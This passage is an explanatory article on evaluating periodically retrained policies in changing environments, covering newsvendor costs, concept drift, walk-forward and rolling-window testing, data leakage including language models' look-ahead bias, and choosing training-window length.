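# Evaluating periodically retrained policies in changing environments by their outcome distributions

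## Policies, changing environments and retraining on moving windows

A policy is a rule that maps what a decision-maker observes to an action, such as how much stock to order or how to divide a portfolio. Companies and researchers often learn policies from data. Because the conditions behind the data change, they retrain the policy at intervals on a moving window of recent records. They test this procedure by replaying history in order. They train on data up to some date, apply the policy to the following period, record the results, then move the date forward and repeat. Forecasters call this rolling-origin evaluation, and traders call it walk-forward analysis. The results from the successive periods form a distribution.

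### Policies and predictors

A predictor estimates a quantity. A policy commits someone to an action, and the action has a cost. Consider a shop that orders bread every morning. A forecasting model may put tomorrow's demand at 16 loaves, but the shop still has to choose an order, and the right choice depends on what mistakes cost. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. An, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Nonstationary Newsvendor with (and without) Predictions*, write the cost of ordering q units when customers want d units as

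b × max(0, d − q) + h × max(0, q − d),

where b is the cost of each unit short and h the cost of each unit left over.

Suppose a missing loaf costs the shop b = $3 in lost profit, an unsold loaf costs h = $1, and demand on the last five days was 10, 12, 14, 18 and 26 loaves. The distribution function at x is the share of these numbers at or below x, so it is 0.6 at 14 and 0.8 at 18. The 0.75 quantile is the smallest value at which the distribution function reaches 0.75, which here is 18. By a classic result, the order with the lowest average cost is the b/(b + h) quantile of demand. For this shop b/(b + h) is 0.75, so it should order 18 loaves, although mean demand is 16. Over the five days, an order of 18 would have cost $8.40 a day on average, and an order of 16 would have cost $9.60. Even so, *Business Metric-Aware Forecasting for Inventory Management* (2023) cites work that forecasts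 mean demand and uses the forecast as the order.

Each order quantity produces a distribution of daily costs. An order of 18 gives costs of $8, $6, $4, $0 and $24. An order of 26 gives $16, $14, $12, $8 and $0, which is worse on average ($10), but its worst day costs $16 rather than $24. An owner who could not absorb a $24 loss might reasonably prefer the order of 26. Measures such as conditional value at risk, the average outcome in a stated worst fraction of cases, make this preference precise.

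Using forecasts can lower a policy's cost or raise it. An and colleagues forecast daily customer numbers at two stores of the Rossmann drugstore chain with the same fitting procedure. At the first store, the forecasts explained most of the variation (an R² of 0.88), and a policy that relied on them entirely cost $14,454, compared with $28,303 for a policy that ignored them. At the second store, the R² was 0.11, and relying on the forecasts raised the cost from $23,460 to $35,600. An and colleagues also designed a policy to use forecasts only when they are accurate, which cost $14,454 at the first store and $23,899 at the second.

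The timing of the decision matters too. In *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026), a newsvendor can place and cancel orders over several periods before the sale. Forecasts that changed a lot from one period to the next did not hurt a newsvendor who waited for the last forecast, but could hurt one who committed earlier. A score for the forecasts alone would not show this, and much of the evidence on retraining consists of such scores. For example, Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, compared schedules from continuous retraining to none, partly on sales data from Walmart and from US online sellers, but measured forecast accuracy and stability, so the results bear only indirectly on a shop's ordering policy.

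Each morning's bread order is nearly a separate problem, because leftover bread goes stale. In other settings, an action changes the next situation. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar, 2019) gives the example of traffic lights, where the policy uses the queues at a junction to set the length of each green signal, and the green signals then change the queues. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies through rewards, deals with sequences of decisions like these.

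### How the environment changes

The shop's sales records come from a data-generating process, the mechanism in the world (weather, prices, habits, competitors) that produces the observations and the consequences of each order. Nobody observes this process directly. Non-stationarity is change in the process over time. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) uses a strict definition: a series is stationary if the joint distribution function of any run of consecutive values stays the same when the run shifts to another date. By that definition, trends, sudden breaks, changes in volatility and even predictable seasonal patterns all make a series non-stationary.

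Machine-learning researchers call such change concept drift. They describe the process by the joint distribution P(x, y) of the inputs x (weather, weekday, price) and the result y, here demand. It factors into P(x), how often each input occurs, and P(y | x), how the result depends on the inputs. A wetter spring changes only P(x), because rainy days become more frequent but customers behave on them as before. If a large office across the street closes, P(y | x) changes, because the same weather and price now bring fewer customers. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, call a change in the inputs alone covariate shift and a change in the relation distributional shift. After covariate shift, the old records still describe the right relation, though they may include few cases of the kind that has become common, such as rainy days. Distributional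 shift makes the old records misleading even under familiar conditions, so a shop that relies on them will order the wrong amount.

Data alone may not reveal which kind of change has occurred. Barboza and colleagues describe a treatment that doctors give more often to severely ill patients, who are also less likely to recover. If severe illness becomes more common, the observed link between treatment and recovery can change even though the treatment works as before on each patient. Retraining a model that has no measure of severity will fit it to the changed correlation. The causal structure can also change. For example, demand for a product may depend only on its price until a new tax begins to affect demand directly.

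Changes also differ in how they unfold over time. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) marks the start and end of each change and defines its width as the interval between them, so an abrupt change has width zero. During a gradual change, the old and new conditions coexist, with more and more observations coming from the new one. Incremental change has no clear before and after; *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the example of payment fraudsters who move slowly from stolen credit cards to virtual cards and bots. In a recurring change, an old condition returns, as rush-hour traffic does every evening. Padakandla and colleagues treat the environment as switching at unknown times between a finite number of models. A period during which one model holds is a regime, though real processes need not divide neatly into regimes.

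When grocery shopping changed abruptly in March 2020 and pandemic shoppers emptied the shelves, a measure of how well the delivery company Instacart predicted product availability fell from 93% to 61%, according to Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*. Instacart had trained the model on several weeks of data and switched to ten days at most, accepting less data so that it would be more recent. By June the measure had risen to about 85%. The company had also retuned the model and begun to rescore products every hour instead of every three hours, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the shorter window alone. The model only predicts availability, but Instacart acts on its predictions by suggesting that the customer mark a replacement when an item's score is low.

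All these changes come from outside, but a policy can also change its own environment. For example, a shop may run out of bread so often that regular customers go elsewhere. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, call external change passive and change caused by the policy active. Their toy example is a robot that earns 10 points a day for running and 8 for walking. Running wears out the motors, which lowers the next day's points for both. Running still earns more than walking on any single day, so a method that attributes the wear to outside causes will keep choosing it and make the damage worse.

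### Rolling windows, expanding windows and the walk-forward timeline

Retraining a policy requires choosing which past data to use. A rolling window has a fixed length, so the oldest data drop out as new data arrive. An expanding window keeps all past data. After an abrupt change, a rolling window eventually drops all data from the old regime, while an expanding window keeps them. Keeping those data helps only if the old regime returns or still resembles the present.

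In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation*, first presented at a 2023 workshop, Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues (2026) used rolling windows to train policies that divide a portfolio each day between cash and the S&P 500 sector indices. Each window had five years of training data, one validation year for picking the best of five training runs, and one test year. There were ten windows, each starting a year after the previous one. The last column below shows the training data that an expanding window would have used.

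| Window | Training | Validation | Test | Training data with an expanding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2006–2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2006–2010 |
| 2 | 2007–2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2006–2011 |
| 3 | 2008–2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2006–2012 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 2015–2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2006–2019 |

The year 2012 is the test year in window 1, the validation year in window 2 and part of the training data in window 3. This is legitimate as long as each policy's training and selection use no information from its own test year or later. Together, the test years form a ten-year record. Over that record, the learned policies had an average Sharpe ratio (return per unit of volatility) of 1.17, compared with 0.68 for mean-variance optimisation, a standard method in finance, both without transaction costs.

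The validation year falls between training and test, so the newest training data are already a year old when the test begins. Each round of training also started from the previous round's best policy, so data from 2006 may still have influenced the 2021 policy long after leaving the window. Because the replay uses fixed historical prices, which the policy's trades cannot move, it cannot show active change.

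Other studies use different training and testing schedules. *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026), on market-neutral stock portfolios, uses 22 rolling windows, each with 36 months of training, six of validation and six of testing. The test periods do not overlap and cover January 2014 to December 2024. *DeePM* (2026), on trading across macroeconomic markets, uses an expanding window. It retrains every five years on all data from 1990 up to that point, and tests from 2010 to 2025.

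A policy still receives new observations between retraining dates. *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (Tashman, 2000) distinguishes updating, which feeds new data to a model with fixed coefficients, from recalibration, which fits the coefficients again. A frozen policy is trained once and then only updated, which makes it the natural baseline for judging whether retraining was worthwhile.

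### Why shuffled cross-validation misleads

Outside time-series work, the usual test of a predictor is k-fold cross-validation. The tester shuffles the records, splits them into, for example, five parts, trains on four, scores on the fifth, and repeats until every part has been the test set. This uses the data efficiently if the records are independent and the process is constant. If the process changes, the test becomes too easy. Suppose the office across from the bread shop closed at the end of June. A shuffled test on that year's sales trains the model on some July days and scores it on others, but on the first of July the shop had no July sales to train on. Neighbouring days also resemble each other, so most test days are very similar to a day in the training set.

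Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, tested eleven methods of estimating a predictor's error on 62 real series. They applied each method to the first 70% of a series, then retrained the predictor on that 70% and compared the estimate with its actual error on the last 30%. Shuffled cross-validation had the best average rank on the 31 stationary series but was among the worst on the 31 non-stationary ones, where the best methods trained on one stretch and tested on the next. Over the whole collection, cross-validation tended to understate the error, while methods that kept the order of time, including walk-forward schemes, tended to overstate it. One likely reason for the overstatement is that early windows have little training data. For expanding windows, *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) therefore recommends reporting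 each window's score against the size of its training set, since a single average combines scores from sets of different sizes.

How much random splitting overstates a model's performance varies considerably. In *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026), shuffled cross-validation gave an error of 11.02%, while a rolling test with monthly retraining gave 11.63%. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), on predicting ad clicks, found that a random split overstated how well three models ranked likely clicks at one date but made almost no difference at another. In *EasyResearch* (2026), shuffled cross-validation underestimated the error by an average of 19% over 15 series. A test on the final period was close to unbiased but just as erratic from series to series, and with so few series the difference in bias was not statistically significant. Shuffled cross-validation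 more clearly harmed model choice. On five random walks, where repeating the last value is the best possible forecast, it picked a machine-learning model every time, and all five did worse than repeating the last value.

Hewamalage and colleagues make an exception for models that use only a series' own past values and leave no correlation in their errors, accepting shuffled cross-validation for these, whereas *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* calls it unusable on any data with dependence over time. The exception does not cover a shop whose model uses weather and prices. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports that splitting the available past into training and validation parts at random generally produced better models than splitting it by date. One explanation it examines is the lag created when a split by date reserves the newest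 records for validation and the model trains on older ones, as happened to the portfolio policies with their year-long gap. This is a reason to think carefully about how to divide the data before the test date, but it does not support shuffling the test period itself.

### Origins of the practice

The method has separate roots in forecasting and in trading. Hewamalage and colleagues name Armstrong and Grohman (1972) among the first to describe rolling-origin evaluation. Tashman observed that by 2000 forecasters had considered which series and error measures to use, but had not formally analysed how to carry out the tests. Tashman's guidelines covered fixed and rolling origins, and fixed and rolling windows. For traders, Robert Pardo presented walk-forward analysis in the 1992 book *Design, Testing and Optimization of Trading Systems*. The trader optimises a strategy's settings on one stretch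 of prices, applies them to the next stretch, rolls both forward, and judges the strategy on the combined results of the later stretches. Researchers who work with continuous data streams call the same idea prequential evaluation, in which each new observation first tests the model and then trains it.

Average error is often enough to evaluate a forecaster, but someone who runs a policy must also endure its bad periods, some of which may be unlike any in the record. The question is therefore what we can learn from a periodically retrained policy's outcomes over a series of past test windows about how it will perform after the data-generating process changes again.

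## The thing being tested is a retraining procedure

In the portfolio study by Sood and colleagues, ten different policies produced the ten-year record, so the average Sharpe ratio of 1.17 describes the retraining procedure rather than any single policy. That procedure consists of the learning algorithm, the five-year window, the yearly schedule and the rule for picking the best of five training runs.

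Write A for the procedure and D(m) for the data available at date m, when test window m begins. Then

policy(m) = A(D(m)),

result(m) = S(outcomes of policy(m) in test window m),

where S is a summary such as total cost or the Sharpe ratio. A walk-forward test keeps A fixed while D(m) changes. Some procedures need further inputs. Sood and colleagues started each round of training from the previous round's best policy, so their A also takes policy(m − 1). Training usually involves random numbers as well, so the same data can yield different policies. Testing a frozen policy is a different exercise, in which policy(1) acts in every window and the results show how one policy ages.

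The distinction matters to anyone deploying the newest policy, because that policy has no test results yet. The evidence for it is how well earlier policies from the same procedure performed, and this evidence weakens if the procedure changes. When Instacart shortened its training window, past results with the longer window no longer described the model in use. Similarly, if a trading desk switches its policy off after a bad month, the replay results don't describe what the desk does unless the replay includes a rule for switching off.

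### Comparing methods instead of models

Giacomini and White (2006) made this case for forecasts in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, arguing that which of two forecasting methods will do better in future depends on more than the model. The working-paper version (Giacomini and White, 2003) defines a forecasting method as the model together with the estimation procedure and the choice of data for estimation. A good model can forecast badly if its parameters are estimated imprecisely or change over time.

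They contrast their approach with that of West (1996), which compares the models themselves. Let f and g be two models' forecasts of a quantity Y. West's null hypothesis, the statement that the test tries to reject, is

E[(Y − f(β\*))² − (Y − g(γ\*))²] = 0,

where β\* and γ\* are the values that the parameter estimates would approach with unlimited data. Giacomini and White's null hypothesis is

E[(Y − f(β̂ₜ))² − (Y − g(γ̂ₜ))² | Fₜ] = 0,

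where β̂ₜ and γ̂ₜ are the estimates the forecaster actually has at date t, and Fₜ is everything known at that date.

Suppose one model forecasts bread demand by its average, and a larger model adds ten inputs unrelated to demand. With unlimited data, the ten extra coefficients would be zero and the two models would give the same forecast, so West's hypothesis holds. With real data, the estimated coefficients are never exactly zero. If the useless inputs are independent and normally distributed, fitting the larger model by least squares to 50 days of sales raises the mean squared forecast error by about 26%. With 500 days, the increase is about 2%. The increase in error therefore depends on the length of the training window, which a comparison at β\* and γ\* cannot show.

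Giacomini and White add that laws, technology and the way agencies measure the economy keep changing, which gives forecasters a reason to drop old data. They treat the window length as one of the choices being compared, whereas the split between estimation and evaluation data is arbitrary in West's approach. Their theory assumes a rolling window of fixed length, so estimation error never disappears. It does not cover expanding windows. They also treat the rule for selecting a model as part of the method. In their application to eight US economic series, a procedure that selected predictors step by step often did worse than naive benchmarks.

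The test has a weakness in its null hypothesis, which requires the expected difference in loss to be zero at every date. For squared error, the expected difference between forecasts f and g at date t is (μ − f)² − (μ − g)², where μ is the mean of Y given what is known at t. This is zero only if the forecasts are equal or lie equally far on opposite sides of μ, which is very unlikely to happen at every date while the estimates keep changing as the window moves. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* concludes that the null hypothesis cannot be valid with a rolling window. This is a problem for the significance test, but the reasons for evaluating a method together with its window still hold.

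For policies, the cost of the outcomes replaces squared error. A policy can also affect the records it later learns from. A shop that orders 18 loaves and sells out never learns that customers wanted 26. A replay gives A the records produced under the policy the shop used at the time, and these may differ from the records A would have produced.

### Later information in the training data

D(m) should contain only what was available at date m. This is stricter than using only records dated before m, and replays can violate it in several ways.

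One is tuning on the test windows. Suppose a researcher tries training windows of one to ten years, runs every test with each length, and reports the best. The length used for 2012 then depends on results from 2021, so A itself contains later information. Rossi and Inoue (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Window Size Choice*, warn that repeating a forecast test with different window sizes can amount to data snooping, and propose tests that consider many sizes together. The researcher could also make tuning part of A, so that each choice uses only earlier data, as Sood and colleagues did with their validation years. (Picking the best of many complete backtests inflates the result even if each backtest is clean.)

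Revised data can give a policy later information in a less visible way. Statistical agencies correct many figures after first publishing them, so a replay that gives a 2015 policy today's version of 2015 employment includes corrections that weren't available then. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of dated financial facts, avoids this by using economic figures as first released. It also reverses later adjustments for stock splits to recover share prices as quoted at the time.

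The choice of what to trade can also depend on hindsight. *GIFT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested trading policies on portfolios of five large US companies from December 2020 to December 2023. The technology portfolio holds Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Alphabet and Meta, but someone choosing five technology shares in 2020 might well have left out Nvidia. The baseline policy traded the same shares, so the choice probably distorts the returns themselves more than the difference in returns between the policies.

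Labels may arrive late, as when a lender needs years to learn whether a borrower has repaid. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining schedules partly on about 1.35 million loans from the lender LendingClub. Dasari used only information available when each loan was made as inputs, which keeps later information out of them. But the simulation reveals each loan's final outcome immediately after the prediction, so models can be retrained on labels that no lender would have yet. Dasari also kept only loans with a final outcome. Among recent loans, this can overrepresent those that ended early through default or early repayment, because the rest are still running.

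Finally, a new model takes time to train and deploy, and the old one keeps serving in the meantime. In one of Dasari's settings, training takes 500 steps of the data stream and deployment takes another 20. If retraining is scheduled every 500 steps, a model whose training starts at step 500 goes live at step 1,020. No new training can start before then, so the retraining due at step 1,000 never happens. Every second retraining is skipped, so the model is retrained every 1,000 steps instead of every 500. With a delay of δ, the policy in test window m should be A(D(m − δ)).

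### Purging, embargo and combinatorial splits

A label can also cover a period that extends into the test window. Suppose a trading policy learns from ten-day changes in a share's closing price and must be ready on the morning of 1 July. The label for 20 June is complete at the close on 30 June, so the policy can learn from that record. The label for 21 June depends on the closing price on 1 July, which nobody knows yet. Purging means removing such records from the training set, here those of 21–30 June.

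Marcos López de Prado developed purged cross-validation in 2017 for tests that train on data from both sides of the test period. If the test covers July and its last label runs to 10 August, purging also removes the training records from 1–10 August. An embargo then removes further days because the effects of events in July may linger in prices. A five-day embargo removes 11–15 August, so the training data resume on 16 August.

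| Dates of the records | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 June | Training |
| 21–30 June | Purged, because their labels run into July |
| 1–31 July | Test |
| 1–10 August | Purged, because test labels run into these days |
| 11–15 August | Embargo |
| From 16 August | Training |

A walk-forward test stops training before the test window, so it needs the purge in June but no embargo.

Combinatorial purged cross-validation divides the history into N consecutive blocks and tests on every possible choice of k blocks, each time training on the remaining blocks after purging and embargo. With N = 6 and k = 2, there are 15 splits, and each block serves as test data five times. The tester can join these 30 block results into five complete paths through the history. A walk-forward test yields only one path, whose result may be due to luck.

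Most of these results, however, do not fit the definition of a retraining procedure. Only six of the 30 come from policies trained only on earlier blocks: the five results for block 6, and the result for block 5 when blocks 5 and 6 are tested together. In the other 24, the training data include at least one later block. Suppose the office across from the bread shop closes at the start of block 4. Every policy tested on block 4 will have trained on data from after the closure, in block 5, block 6 or both. Purging removes records near the boundary, but the remaining records from those later blocks still reflect the closure. The five paths also reuse one history, so they are not independent trials. The method can show how much a learner's results depend on its training data while the process is stable, but it provides little evidence of how a policy copes with a regime it has never seen.

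### A frozen interface and a fresh agent

The protocol in *GIFT* is harder to classify. Wu and colleagues use a language model to write two pieces of code for a trading agent, one that computes extra market indicators and one that adds rewards for controlling risk. They call this code the interface. Before each of six test windows, which last about half a year each, the language model proposes several interfaces, an agent trains with each on earlier data, and the language model revises its proposals based on the results. Wu and colleagues then freeze the interface with the highest Sharpe ratio on the earlier data. A newly initialised agent trains with that interface on the first half of the test window and trades in the second half, and only the second half counts towards the score.

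Training inside the test window is legitimate here because all the training data come before the scored period. In the window from January to June 2022, for example, the agent trains roughly from January to March and trades from April to June. In the notation above, m is the middle of the window. A has two stages, a design stage that uses the history before the window and a training stage that uses about three months of recent data. Each window has its own interface and its own agent, so the six results together measure how this two-stage procedure performs, not how a single frozen interface would perform from 2020 to 2023.

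Seen this way, the main comparison is somewhat uneven, because GIFT's interface drew on earlier history that the baseline never used. The baseline agent trained on the same three months as GIFT's agent, with plain price data and ordinary returns as its reward. GIFT did better in 160 of 180 comparisons across six portfolios, six windows and five performance measures, and in 65 of 90 in a repeat on one portfolio with three random seeds. Wu and colleagues also ran a stronger baseline that first trained on the earlier history. GIFT did better in 28 of 30 comparisons against it, though with only one random seed.

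The language model is a more serious problem. It received only market data from before each window, but Wu and colleagues name neither the model nor its training cutoff. A model in use in 2026 had probably been trained on a lot of text about the markets of 2021 to 2023. Any leak from that text would be less direct than if the model picked shares itself, because the prompts describe the market through statistics and a general label such as "crisis", and the model can only combine indicators and rules from a fixed library. Still, the procedure as a whole does not clearly satisfy the condition on D(m).

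### What a language model has already seen

*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) calls this problem parametric look-ahead bias, because the later information is in the model's parameters, where filtering its inputs cannot remove it.

Qian and colleagues measured how much of this information models can reproduce. They wrote multiple-choice questions about US economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. Their main score leaves out questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's value. GPT-5 scored 76%, compared with about 27% for guessing. It claimed to know the answer to only 38% of the full set of questions, and when it denied knowing, it was still right 61% of the time. Telling the model to answer as if it were a past date, a common precaution, cut GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1% but its accuracy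 only from 76% to 75%. A backtest that relied on this precaution would count such answers as forecasts.

Another precaution is to test only on periods after the developer's stated cutoff, the date at which the training data are supposed to end. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5's accuracy dropped at about the stated date. Llama-3.3-70B's dropped ten quarters earlier, so waiting until the stated date was needlessly cautious. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) found the more dangerous error, stated cutoffs that were too early. OpenAI gives February 2026 as the cutoff for GPT-5.6-Sol, but the model's accuracy on financial facts reached its lower level only in June. For GPT-6-Astra, the stated cutoff was April and accuracy reached its lower level in June. The findings may differ partly because Qian and colleagues place the end of a model's knowledge halfway down the drop in accuracy,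 while *FinCutBench* places it at the bottom.

Showing that a model can recall past facts does not show how much that recall inflates a policy's results. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five trading agents built on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. It compared their results in a period in 2021 with those in a period in late 2024, chosen because the market rose by similar amounts (13.8% and 13.4%). The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later period, and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower. When the researchers altered the news, prices or indicators given to the agents, between 69% and 82% of predictions stayed the same. This suggests that the agents relied on something other than their inputs, although a habit of recommending the same popular shares would also keep predictions from changing.

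Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show why a drop in performance after a model's cutoff is weak evidence of leakage. A model legitimately knows more about conditions close to its cutoff, and this knowledge goes stale. They scored five leading models on forecasting questions that all resolved after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, a pattern testers usually attribute to leakage. Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone cannot distinguish leakage from knowledge going stale, however many questions a tester adds. The tester needs outside information, such as an exact cutoff at which to look for a sudden jump, or a similar model with an earlier cutoff.

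They found one clear case using such references, in which GPT-5.5's advantage over archived forecasts from earlier models in its family dropped abruptly at its December 2025 cutoff, by 0.078 in squared forecast error. Comparisons of four leading models with models from other companies found no significant jump at the leading models' own cutoffs, but could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

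Even partial leakage can greatly reduce a model's measured error. Suppose a model without later information would give an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. The squared error is 0.6² = 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09. Leakage can reduce the error most when the outcome is surprising. Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. With heavy exposure, knowing the outcomes reduced the error by 0.128 on the hardest fifth of questions and by 0.010 on the easiest fifth. These are forecasts of yes-or-no events, but the result is worrying for policies too, because the surprises in a policy's record include market crashes and sudden shortages. Leakage would probably do most to hide the policy's worst outcomes.

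*FinCutBench* compares four models with an older one, Qwen2.5-72B, on the same tasks. Li and colleagues asked the models to rank 30 US shares and funds by their return over the coming month. After the boundary of the models' measured knowledge, the correlation between their rankings and the actual returns fell by 0.331 more than the older model's did. In China the difference was 0.051, which was not significant. GPT-5.6-Sol recalled 87% of companies' quarterly earnings before the boundary and 31% after it. The errors in its earnings forecasts did not grow significantly compared with the older model's, so a model can evidently remember results without forecasting better. The US ranking result may overstate leakage, because Qwen2.5-72B may be a weak comparison model. Zhang and Stadie found that a weak comparison model makes leakage look larger, since it has little recent knowledge to go out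 of date.

Several groups have tried to measure or reduce the problem within the task. *HindsightBench* (2026) estimates a model's knowledge cutoff from the same dated decisions that the tester wants to evaluate. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives a model only the date, asks which way a share moved, and uses the model's confidence to measure likely recall. Li, Wang and Ma adjust the model's output to reduce the influence of remembered outcomes. Across eleven models, this raised the correlation between rankings inside and outside the training period from 0.779 to 0.846, so some distortion apparently remained.

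A faithful replay would use, at each date m, a language model trained only on text from before m. This would also be more realistic, since nobody trading in 2021 could have used a model from 2026. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a separate model from scratch for each cutoff year, using about 100 billion tokens (word fragments) per model. It reports that access to later text gave its instruction-tuned models an advantage of 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) in predicting share returns. But such models are still small. Qian and colleagues tested three families of them, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and found accuracy close to guessing both before and after the cutoffs.

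A tester who wants to use a leading model can keep only the test windows that begin after the model's measured knowledge cutoff. This leaves very little data. The ranking test in *FinCutBench* had three months of it for the GPT models.

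## How much of the past to use

Training windows range from days to years. Instacart cut its window to ten days in 2020, while Sood and colleagues trained portfolio policies on five years of data. A short window gives noisy estimates because it contains few records, while a long one may include records from conditions that no longer hold.

### The trade-off between drift and noise

Suppose the bread shop estimates today's mean demand by averaging the last k days. It has one observation per day, and the mean moves by at most D from one day to the next. The oldest day in the window lies k − 1 days back, so its mean is at most (k − 1)D away from today's, and the same limit holds for the average over the window. Random variation adds a second error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, bound the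 total error, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, by

(k − 1)D + 1/√k.

Here the unit is roughly the standard deviation of one day's demand. For D = 0.001, the bound works out as follows.

| Days in window (k) | Drift, (k − 1)D | Noise, 1/√k | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.316 | 0.33 |
| 63 | 0.062 | 0.126 | 0.19 |
| 250 | 0.249 | 0.063 | 0.31 |
| 500 | 0.499 | 0.045 | 0.54 |

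Adding a day to the window raises the drift term by D and lowers the noise term by about 1/(2k^(3/2)). The total is smallest where these two changes are equal, which gives

k = (2D)^(−2/3).

For D = 0.001, the best window is about 63 days. The best window scales as D to the power −2/3, and the error at that window as D to the power 1/3. If the mean drifts eight times as fast, the best window shrinks to a quarter of its length, about 16 days, and the error doubles from 0.19 to 0.37.

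Suppose daily demand has a standard deviation of 6 loaves and its mean moves by at most 0.02 loaves a day. The bound becomes 0.02(k − 1) + 6/√k, and the window that minimizes it is about four weeks. The window should be longer if the records are noisier, or if the quantity being estimated depends on only a few of them, as the average cost on the worst 5% of days does.

The bound covers the worst case, in which the mean always drifts in the same direction. If the mean instead moves up or down by D at random each day, the movements partly cancel. The typical error is then about √(D²k/3 + 1/k), which is smallest at k = √3/D. For D = 0.001 that is about 1,730 days, so a shop that chose 63 days to guard against steady drift would discard a lot of useful data. The best window depends on both the pattern and the speed of change, and the shop rarely knows either.

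After an abrupt change, it may seem obvious to drop everything from before it. But Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, point to a 2007 result by Pesaran and Timmermann that older observations can still be worth keeping. The simplest case shows why. Suppose the shop has n days of sales since the office across the street closed and m days from before, and the closure shifted mean demand by s standard deviations. Averaging only the new days gives a mean squared error of 1/n. Averaging all of them gives (ms/(n + m))² + 1/(n + m), which is smaller whenever

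s² < 1/n + 1/m.

Ten days after the closure, with 90 earlier days on record, the old data help if demand fell by less than a third of a standard deviation, or two loaves. By 100 days after the closure, they help only if demand fell by less than about 0.15 standard deviations, or 0.9 loaves.

### An adaptive window for assessing a model

The shop can't apply these formulas directly because it doesn't know how fast demand is drifting. Han and colleagues estimate a given model's current average loss from its losses in past periods, and they avoid needing to know the rate of drift by comparing windows with each other.

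They first compute the average loss over the last k periods, m(k), for every possible k. They then estimate how far noise could have moved each average:

noise(k) = v√(2 log(2/δ)/n) + 8M log(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where n is the number of records in the window, v their standard deviation, M the width of the range in which losses can fall, and δ a small probability of failure that the user chooses.

The next step is to estimate the bias from old data. If the process has not changed, the averages over a long window and a shorter one should differ only by noise. Han and colleagues therefore compare window k with every shorter window i and keep the largest disagreement that noise cannot explain:

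bias(k) = the largest value of |m(k) − m(i)| − noise(k) − noise(i) over all i up to k, or zero if that is negative.

Finally, they choose the k with the smallest sum of bias(k) and noise(k). With made-up figures for the daily cost of the shop's ordering policy, and only three candidate windows, the calculation looks like this:

| Window | Average cost | Noise | Bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $9.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
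| 40 days | $8.60 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 160 days | $6.00 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.60 |

The 10-day and 40-day averages differ by $0.40, well within the noise. The 160-day average is $2.60 below the 40-day average, and noise accounts for at most $1.50 of that, so the bias is at least $1.10. The method therefore selects 40 days and estimates the current cost at $8.60.

Han and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting error is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest error bound that any window could achieve. Under steady drift, the method matches the D^(1/3) rate without requiring the user to know D. If the process last changed K periods ago, the method does about as well as if the user had known K. The proof assumes bounded losses and independent records. Sales on neighbouring days are usually correlated, so a shop's estimates would be noisier than the formula allows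 for.

This method chooses data for assessing a model, and the best data for training one may differ. Suppose the shop always orders 18 loaves, with the same costs as before ($3 for each missing loaf and $1 for each unsold one). If demand is 15 loaves every day, the shop loses $3 a day on three unsold loaves. If demand then rises to 19, it loses $3 a day on one missing loaf. The policy's cost hasn't changed, so a window covering both periods gives the right assessment. But a new policy trained on that window would also learn from days when demand was 15, although it is now 19.

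The method can still choose a training window indirectly, by comparing models trained on different windows. Han and colleagues trained models on windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 periods, then compared their adaptive choice among these models with choices based on fixed validation windows of the same lengths. In estimating the weekly share of machine-learning papers that concern deep learning, the adaptive method had a mean excess error of 0.0024, compared with 0.0017 for the best fixed validation window (64 weeks) and 0.0067 for the worst (one week). In predicting Dubai apartment prices, it had a mean squared error of 0.071, compared with 0.069 for the best fixed window (four months) and 0.095 for the worst (all available months). So it was never the best on real data, but it avoided the large losses from a badly chosen window. These experiments set M to zero, which removes the second part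 of the noise term, so the guarantee does not strictly cover the version tested.

### Choosing a training window for tail risk

Li and colleagues choose the training data directly. They forecast two measures of the risk of a large daily loss on an investment, value at risk and expected shortfall. Value at risk is a level that losses exceed on only a small share of days, and expected shortfall is another name for CVaR. Noise is a serious problem here because, if the forecast concerns the worst 5% of days, a 250-day window contains only about 12 of them.

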